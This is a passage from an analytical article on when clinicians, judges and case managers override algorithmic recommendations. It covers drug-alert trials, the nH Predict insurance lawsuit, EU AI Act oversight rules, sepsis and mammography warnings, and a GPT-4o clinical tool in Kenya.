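| Design | What an override takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive text | Nothing | The emergency department in Seoul |
| Soft stop | Closing a window | Most pop-up reminders |
| Required reason | Picking or typing a reason | Allergy alerts in Birmingham |
| Another person's approval | A phone call | The warfarin alert in Philadelphia |
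| Full block | No override possible | A fixed limit on the dose or supply |

Studies use the term "hard stop" for alerts that can put very different demands on the doctor. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, a hard stop is any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, possibly with a single click. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, it is an alert that prevents the order unless the user does something substantial, such as calling a specialist.

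### The warfarin trial

Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept doing so. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's randomized trial of a stronger intervention.

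The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals and covered 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. It randomly assigned them either to keep receiving pharmacists' calls or to get a nearly hard stop. In the second group, the software refused the order and displayed a notice that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin had to cancel the antibiotic first, and those who thought the antibiotic was urgent had to phone the pharmacy. They could override the stop without a call only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

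| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (in the second group, orders that would have caused one) | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

Clinicians with the hard stop reordered after 43% of alerts and the others after 86.5%, so the stop cut reordering by half, a very large effect for a drug alert. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the stop as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

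Four patients in the hard-stop group did not get a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment, and two others got their warfarin one day and three days late. The university's ethics board ended the trial early because of these cases. It had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical.

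These four patients needed an override, and their treatment was late even though their clinicians could phone the pharmacy. The trial's main measure could not detect these delays because it counted every abandoned order as a success, including orders the patient needed.

If the alerts were spread evenly over patients, the stop changed what happened to roughly 23 of the 52, and about one in six of those changes was a delay in necessary treatment. The stop was worthwhile if sparing five patients the combination did more good than one such delay did harm. The trial can't settle that. The researchers found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. But the team hadn't reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs, so nobody knows how many bleeds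 the stop prevented. Strom and Schinnar also don't report how many delays there were among patients whose clinicians got a phone call.

Later research hasn't filled the gap. Powers and colleagues, who reviewed studies of hard stops in 2018, concluded that they can be effective but that hospitals should use them sparingly and keep revising them in response to users. The wider literature on prescribing alerts is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 69 studies, including 13 randomized trials. Researchers in only two of those trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies took account of the time of year. Alerts against unnecessary tests and treatments have a mixed record. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* covers 28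 studies, 12 of which had favorable results.

A hard stop can also block a correct prescription when the patient's record is incomplete. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports on a pilot trial, in a large health system, of alerts for mistakes in starting two newer blood thinners. Although the designers had consulted users at several stages, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete records. That rate is far lower than for the allergy and kidney alerts in ordinary use, and a doctor can dismiss a false alert in seconds. If the software had blocked the orders instead, it would have held up about one correct prescription for every fourteen orders that warranted an alert.

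### Reasons that nobody checks

Requiring a reason seems like a good compromise because it makes the clinician pause without blocking justified overrides. It also leaves a record to audit.

The records of why people override recommendations are poor. In the Boston kidney study, patients' charts often did not support the reasons given, and much of what doctors typed in Riyadh was gibberish. In North Carolina, some of the opioid alerts asked prescribers a yes-or-no question about whether they were complying with the state's prescribing law instead of asking for a reason.

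The pneumonia exception in Philadelphia worked better. Any clinician who met the hard stop could have avoided the phone call by claiming the exception, truthfully or not, but only seven of the 194 alerts ended that way. The exception named one condition that a colleague could check against the chart, whereas "benefit outweighs risk" fits any patient. Seven cases are too few to prove that the wording made the difference, and some clinicians may not have noticed the option.

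The same team also tested whether requiring a response changes what doctors prescribe. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with common painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. One group got a commercial alert that needed no answer, and the other got a customized alert that did. Clinicians dropped the order after about 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't. The difference was well within chance, so requiring a response seems to have had no effect.

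This result seems to conflict with evidence from Kentucky, where judges became more lenient once they had to give a reason, however brief, for requiring money bail. But the recommendation was introduced at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to this requirement. Judges also give their reasons aloud to a court officer, while doctors enter theirs in a form. Having to explain a decision to another person may well matter, though neither study tested this.

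### When the employer sets the price

An employer can fire people for overriding an algorithm, which is what naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, is accused of doing. NaviHealth manages nursing-home rehabilitation for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a new patient will need by comparing her with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

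The tool's estimate of days is a prediction, not a recommendation. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained documents suggesting that management had turned it into an instruction. In 2022 the company told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

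Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each. That is 850 days in all, so a 1 percent margin is 8.5 days. If one patient catches an infection and needs ten more days, the manager misses her target unless someone else goes home early. A limit like this restricts overrides whether or not they are right. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the target did not account for differences in patients' health, and that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time.

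Ross and Herman also describe a patient named Walter. Two days before the denial of payment, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate of 16.6 days to assert that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Another of their sources, a former case manager named Lynch, says that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork. Because she gives two reasons, her case doesn't prove that missing the target alone could get a case manager fired.

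UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is not used for coverage decisions and serves "as a guide" to the care a patient may need.

Families of patients sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2023) alleges that the companies deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion.

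The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate", covers only the denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of those were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, so this is another instance of the selective labels problem, and the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for the rest.

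Court rulings so far have been narrow. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law displaced several of the state claims, but he let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two claims survived because the insurer's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, dating back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who make recommendations on post-acute care. She refused the plaintiffs the tool's source code. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), expressly leaves for later whether nH Predict decides coverage. It cites an October 2024 Senate staff report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute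 care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But because UnitedHealth began using the company and its tool at the same time, the rise can't be attributed to the tool, let alone to pressure to follow it.

On September 1, 2026, over the plaintiffs' objection, Elkins let the defendants amend their answer to argue that courts may not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies nearly every allegation. No court has certified a class. The plaintiffs' expert disclosures are due on October 14, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, requires the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. That date may slip, because Elkins also asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

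### A right to overrule, written into law

The surviving claims depend on a promise that people would make the decision. The European Union has written a related promise into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

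The European duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include some tools for courts, police and emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may never cover some of the tools that judges and doctors override most. For example, a plain list of forbidden drug pairs probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

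Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, with little on the consequences they may face for doing it. A case manager with a 1% target can press a button to reject the estimate, but she arguably lacks the "authority" that Article 26 demands. A regulator would have to look at her performance reviews to find that out. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how much bad advice overseers catch.

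### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind rest on an assumption nobody has tested. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed about 40 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit algorithms that could harm people on condition that a person oversees them.
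2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can recognize bad advice and correct it.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
4. The condition therefore gives false comfort, and it helps agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

Human oversight is seldom the only condition on using an algorithm. The AI Act also has rules on data, accuracy and documentation, and the Wisconsin court in *State v. Loomis* required written warnings as well as a judge's own reasons. These other protections remain if oversight fails, but how much they help depends on the place. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a well-built tool, and Dane County's commissioners perhaps did not.

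Human oversight may also serve purposes other than catching errors. Virginia's judges were more lenient with young defendants whom the worksheet had probably ranked correctly, and a defendant may be owed a hearing before a person even if a formula would predict better. These are good reasons to allow discretion in sentencing. They give little support to a rule that presents the overseer as protection against a faulty tool, and they don't help a patient whose insurer has miscounted her days of care.

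Most of the dispute is about whether people can supervise algorithms well. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out that it is odd to ask people to supervise algorithms that agencies bought to make up for human failings. This is less odd than it looks, because the failings that algorithms make up for may not be the ones that would make someone a poor supervisor. A judge who ranks thousands of defendants inconsistently may still notice a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't consider, such as one defendant's broken leg.

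The field evidence suggests that some people can override algorithms well, but that we can't assume people in a new setting will. A minority of the mid-Atlantic judges did better than their tool, and reviewers approved most overrides of dose alerts in Boston's intensive care units but few overrides of kidney alerts in its clinics. This evidence is enough to support Green's argument, since the rules he criticizes assume that people can override well.

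Working conditions explain part of the failure. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A defender of Article 14 could fairly argue that they should therefore get more time, but someone still has to check that the extra time helps. The New York prescribers who saw fewer patients accepted no more alerts than their busier colleagues.

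In Albright's theory, a recommendation lets judges shift blame to whoever wrote it. Green worries that the agency that chose the tool can instead shift blame to the judge, who was free to reject the recommendation. Both can happen in the same case, and then nobody answers for the decision. The nH Predict dispute somewhat resembles this, since employees say they had to follow the number and the company says the number was only a guide.

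Green would move the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then need public review and democratic approval before adopting the tool.

The demand for evidence is the stronger half of this proposal. Kentucky's elected legislature approved the advice given to judges, who still rejected it in about half of the cases it covered, so legislative approval doesn't show how overseers will behave. But few agencies would wait nearly seven years for evidence, as Dane County did, when the result still left room for a modest benefit or harm. They could instead adopt a tool provisionally and monitor it, as the Philadelphia hospitals did. Their ethics board approved the warfarin trial only with a plan for monthly monitoring, and the delays were discovered within six months.

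## Warnings from predictive models and language models in clinics

A doctor who orders warfarin with ibuprofen gets an alert because the two drugs are on a list of dangerous pairs, so she knows the reason for the alert if she disagrees with it. Other hospital software uses a statistical model instead of a list. It estimates the chance that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, or that an X-ray shows a tumor, and warns the clinician when the estimate passes a threshold. The newest tools use a language model, which reads the clinician's notes and comments on them.

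*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed American hospital that replaced its rule-based alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. The old software showed a pop-up whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation (such as fever and a fast pulse) and one for a failing organ. A doctor can respond to an alert from the old rule by pointing out that the patient has a fever because he has just had surgery, but to respond to a model's estimate, she has to examine the patient again and decide whether she believes it.

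Overrides are also harder to define for predictive warnings. Unlike a drug alert, a sepsis warning can arrive when nobody has ordered anything, and the doctor may treat the patient, wait for a blood test or dismiss the warning. Only dismissal is clearly an override, but a delay of several hours can do as much harm. It is also harder to tell afterward whether the warning was right. If treatment keeps the patient from getting worse, the warning looks like a false alarm.

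### Heeded and dismissed warnings

The obvious way to find out whether dismissing warnings does harm is to compare patients whose warnings clinicians heeded with patients whose warnings they didn't. Roy Adams and colleagues did this in the best-known study of TREWS, published in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. The analysis covered the 6,877 who had sepsis and whose warning came before they got antibiotics.

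Patients died less often when a clinician confirmed their warning within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. These figures imply that about 14% of patients with a prompt confirmation died, compared with nearly 18% of the rest.

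But clinicians chose which warnings to confirm, so confirmation was not random. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Adams said the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible, and the researchers call the result an association. According to the article, staffing might be one uncontrolled factor. Patients who waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their survival with or without a warning.

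To see how large this effect could be, suppose confirming a warning does nothing for patients, but overwhelmed wards confirm fewer warnings and also have more deaths.

| Ward | Patients | Confirmed promptly | Deaths among these | Deaths among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed, 12% die | 1,000 | 800 | 96 | 24 |
| Overwhelmed, 20% die | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 120 |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,200 | 176 (14.7%) | 144 (18.0%) |

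The gap is 3.3 points, as large as the one in the TREWS study, although the warnings saved nobody. Adjusting for how ill each patient was would not remove the gap, because patients on the two kinds of ward could be equally ill.

Severity of illness can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose a prompt response cuts deaths from 30% to 25% among the gravely ill and from 6% to 4% among the mildly ill. Clinicians respond promptly to 900 of 1,000 gravely ill patients, whose condition is obvious, and to 300 of 1,000 mildly ill ones. About 20% of the patients with a prompt response die, against 9% of the others, so responding promptly looks harmful even though it reduces deaths in both groups. The TREWS researchers adjusted for such differences, but an adjustment can account only for what the record contains.

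The study also can't show how good the clinicians' dismissals were. Everyone in the comparison had sepsis, so every warning in it was right, and it leaves out the many warnings that clinicians may have correctly dismissed for other patients. In the terms used for bail, the study gives evidence about false overrides but not about the catch rate. It doesn't isolate false overrides either, because the slower group combines patients whose warnings clinicians rejected, never saw, or confirmed after four hours. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the study a trial, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

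Dismissing a warning from a poorer system may do patients very little harm. Mirugwe describes a sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of medical records software. It identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when using data from before they ordered a blood culture. Many of its correct warnings therefore came when doctors already suspected sepsis, and a doctor who dismissed one was probably treating the patient anyway.

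*Systems Bioengineering* also reports a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model, apparently the same one, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were right. These figures imply that in 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis, and the model would have warned about 22 of them and about 159 other patients. A doctor who dismissed every warning would have been right 88% of the time. At one large health system, Mirugwe writes, staff acknowledged just 13% of the model's warnings in 2023. Alert fatigue might explain this, or staff might have judged the model fairly.

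### Trials of sepsis and deterioration warnings

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the warnings and comparing everyone in the two groups, whether or not clinicians heeded them. Few have done so. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, covers 11 studies, only three of which measured patients' outcomes or treatment after a hospital switched the warnings on.

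One of the three was a randomized trial in a Thai hospital with 574 sepsis patients. With the warnings, 68.4% of patients got antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% without. The median wait was already short and fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In a randomized trial with 598 emergency patients at another hospital, where waits were longer, a warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). The message to the pharmacist may explain much of the improvement, because a second person then knew about the patient even if the doctor ignored the warning.

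Other results are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review published in October 2026, includes a randomized study by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found shorter stays and lower mortality with sepsis monitoring. Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Verma and colleagues found lower mortality after a hospital introduced its tool, but when they subtracted the change in a comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Gallo and colleagues used a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky, and found that patients just past the threshold for a deterioration warning were less likely to need escalated care than those just short of it.

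Sepsis mortality may already have been falling when a hospital introduced warnings. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients in four groups of English hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the sepsis screening tools were introduced. When the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the reduction remained significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

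A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). Some of that reduction may come from earlier discharge, because patients in the alert groups went home sooner and 11 of the 18 studies counted only deaths in hospital.

A trial that randomizes warnings can also measure the effect of heeding them, if the software keeps a hidden log of the warnings it would have given in the control group. Suppose 16% of flagged patients die when the warning is hidden and 15% die when clinicians see it. Clinicians promptly treat 40% of flagged patients without the warning and 60% with it. For every 100 flagged patients, the warning leads to prompt treatment for 20 more and prevents one death, so the risk for those 20 falls by 5 percentage points. This assumes that the warning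 helps only by prompting earlier treatment, and the estimate applies only to patients whose treatment the warning changed. The trial would show how many patients died after clinicians dismissed their warnings, but not how many of them prompt treatment would have saved.

### A second look at a mammogram

Dismissed warnings are easier to study in breast screening, because the software can show its warning after the doctor has reached a decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's screening program for women aged 50 to 69. It ran from July 2021 to February 2023.

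In Germany two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. In the study, 119 radiologists could choose for each woman whether to use ordinary software or a viewer with an AI model. The model tagged 57% of examinations as normal and marked the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". A radiologist using the viewer first read the images without any hint that the model found them suspicious. If she judged them normal but the model had marked them for the safety net, a prompt showed her the suspicious area and asked her to accept or reject the suggestion.

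| Step, among 260,739 women with AI support | Number |
|---|---|
| Model marked the images as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged them normal and got the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her judgment | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists kept their first judgment in the other 1,156 cases, an override rate of 52%. Of the women called back after a changed judgment, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all the women called back in the study. The consensus conference made the final decision, and it rejected about half of the changed judgments before the women heard anything.

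Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is certain only for cases the other radiologist had also judged normal, because one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to the conference. The total is still plausible, because it comes to about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it.

The women whose prompts radiologists rejected usually had no further tests, so nobody knows how many had cancer. This is the selective labels problem again. The researchers say the rejections may have been a useful safeguard or missed chances to find cancer early. The next table shows how much depends on how many of these women had cancer. It excludes any cancers that the conference missed.

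| Cancers among the 1,156 rejected prompts | Share of correct prompts that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|
| 23 (2%) | 90% |
| 58 (5%) | 78% |
| 219 (19%, as among accepted prompts) | 48% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since radiologists presumably accepted the prompts that looked most convincing on a second look. They also seem to have considered the prompts before dismissing any, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for examinations that the model left unmarked. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of the 1,156 women later developed cancer.

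Even that won't fully settle which rejections were mistakes. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. Finding these cells can lead to surgery the woman didn't need. A radiologist who rejects a prompt about such a lesion may misread the image and still spare the patient harmful treatment.

The same study also shows people departing from the model in the other direction. In the group with AI support, 8,032 examinations went to a consensus conference although the model had tagged them as normal. The conferences called back 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer, or about one in 95. Not all of these cases were strictly overrides, because the radiologist who raised the suspicion may have been using ordinary software that didn't show the tag. Still, callbacks made despite a normal tag found far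 fewer cancers per woman called back than callbacks that followed the model's warnings. Whether those 20 cancers justify the 1,885 other callbacks depends on how much harm a callback does to a healthy woman.

PRAIM wasn't randomized, and radiologists could choose their software, which complicated the comparison. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary one for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying difficult images. To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer. This correction affects the comparison of 6.7 with 5.7, but the counts of accepted and rejected prompts don't need it. However, those counts come only from examinations where radiologists had chosen to use the AI viewer, and radiologists who avoided it might have rejected more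 prompts.

### Comments on a clinician's notes in Nairobi

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

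Clinical officers, who study for three years and then work a supervised year, provide most primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, which runs a chain of clinics there, built a tool called AI Consult that sends the notes of each visit to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a color. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she does not have to change anything.

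Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated the tool from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly assigned it to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, 57 of 106 in the end. The abstract counts 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. During the other clinicians' visits, the model ran silently and the software recorded the colors they would have seen. The sepsis studies would need a similar record of warnings that clinicians did not see.

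Outside physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded the notes of 5,666 visits. From March onward, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the study's figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the group with the tool and 35% in the group without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%, respectively.

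The graders saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI paid for the study, supplied several of its authors and chose the graders.

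To see how clinicians responded to the most serious warnings, which were red, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final comment on any part of the notes was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who couldn't, so the warnings were changing very little.

Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, judged them generally sound and worked to get clinicians to use them. Engineers had already cut the model's response time to under three seconds, because slow responses had often arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians at each clinic coached their colleagues and showed them real cases in which a warning had improved care. Penda asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because if they write them later, the patient may already have collected the drugs when the model's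 response arrives. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues.

The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. The errors that graders found also fell further. In February, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, and the interval included zero. The campaign can't explain all of the later improvement, because the software got better during February and clinicians had more time to learn from it. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first comment on some part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians also seem to have been making fewer of the mistakes it flagged.

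By the end, about 35 in 100 visits drew an early red warning and 20 were still red when the visit closed, so clinicians appear to have resolved fewer than half. This estimate is rough because a later entry can also turn a visit red. Results also varied widely between clinicians. The best tenth left almost no visits in red by the end, while the worst tenth slipped back despite the coaching.

Clinicians may have had good reasons for leaving a visit red. One complained that the model marked her visit red for prescribing an injection, even after she had written that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The best evidence on how often the clinicians were right comes from the graders, who judged visits without seeing the colors.

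| Color of the model's final comment | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The graders found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red comment on the diagnosis, and no treatment error in about a third of those that ended with a red comment on the treatment. These shares don't measure how often clinicians were right to dismiss a warning, because they include visits by clinicians who never saw the warnings, and because the error a grader found may not be the one the model flagged. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the colors were not clearly related to the graders' verdicts, so ignoring them probably made care no worse.

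The ranking by color shows that the model could distinguish better visits from worse ones, but the gap between red and green doesn't measure the harm of dismissing a red warning, because difficult cases are more likely to end in red and to contain errors whatever the clinician does. The comparison of the two randomized groups avoids this problem, but it measures the benefit of having the warnings, including those clinicians ignored, so it can't distinguish good dismissals from bad ones.

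Penda's managers were also rewarding agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right. This resembles the target at naviHealth, though Penda used praise and coaching, while naviHealth allegedly threatened dismissal. A clinician who wants a better rank can change a correct treatment or add words to her notes until the light turns yellow. If many clinicians had changed correct treatments, the graders should have found more treatment errors, but they found fewer. That average result is reassuring, but some good overrides may still have disappeared along with the bad ones.

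Twelve visits led to patient safety reports, seven of them in the group with the tool. In three of those seven, reviewers thought that following the model's advice would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One of the three concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died after the model had issued several red warnings to check the child's breathing and give oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when the warnings did not always show on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The model's advice did not create a new danger in any of the reports.

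### Did patients do better?

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of Penda's patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had not answered the follow-up call. Researchers then ran a randomized trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Penda clinics to measure the tool's effect on patients directly, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026.

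The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without, a difference of about ten patients if the groups were of equal size. But WEMU reports a 23% fall in treatment failures with the tool. An adjustment for differences between the clinicians or clinics could explain the conflict, and both accounts report that the result was not statistically significant. A panel of experienced Kenyan physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, again rated its users' notes and treatment plans as better.

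Better treatment plans may do little for patients who would have recovered anyway, as most people with a cold or an upset stomach do. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A trial of whether dismissed warnings harm patients would probably need even more people, because many visits produce no serious warning and clinicians dismiss only some of the warnings.

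## Wrong advice from diagnostic AI and how often clinicians reject it

Nobody yet knows how many of the prompts that radiologists rejected in the German screening study were right. Hospital records usually don't show whether a recommendation was right either, so researchers can use them to calculate an override rate but not a catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

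These rates don't show whether the radiologists were rejecting the right findings. The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how good the software was, or that they stopped checking it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which fits either explanation. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too crude a measure to show which is right.

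### Why researchers plant errors

To measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice, researchers need cases with known answers and advice that is wrong in some of them. They could use the tool's own mistakes, but these tend to occur on difficult cases, which doctors also get wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, accuracy was lower on the cases that the AI got wrong even when the physicians saw no AI prediction. If doctors get half of such cases right both with and without the wrong advice, the advice has not lowered their accuracy, although their score looks poor.

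Researchers can avoid this problem by attaching false recommendations to some cases of ordinary difficulty. If clinicians score lower on those cases, the advice is the main cause.

These experiments usually aim to measure automation bias, or uncritical acceptance of advice, which overseers should guard against under the EU's AI Act. The term comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her. A radiologist makes an omission error if she overlooks a tumor because the software didn't mark it.

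Accepting wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, a tool does so in 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 26 cases, and the tool will be right in 18 of them. If the doctor can't tell which 18, she does best by always accepting the tool's answer. She then gets 90 cases right instead of 80, even though she rejects none of the tool's wrong advice. She would be biased only if she also accepted its answer when she had strong evidence of her own against it.

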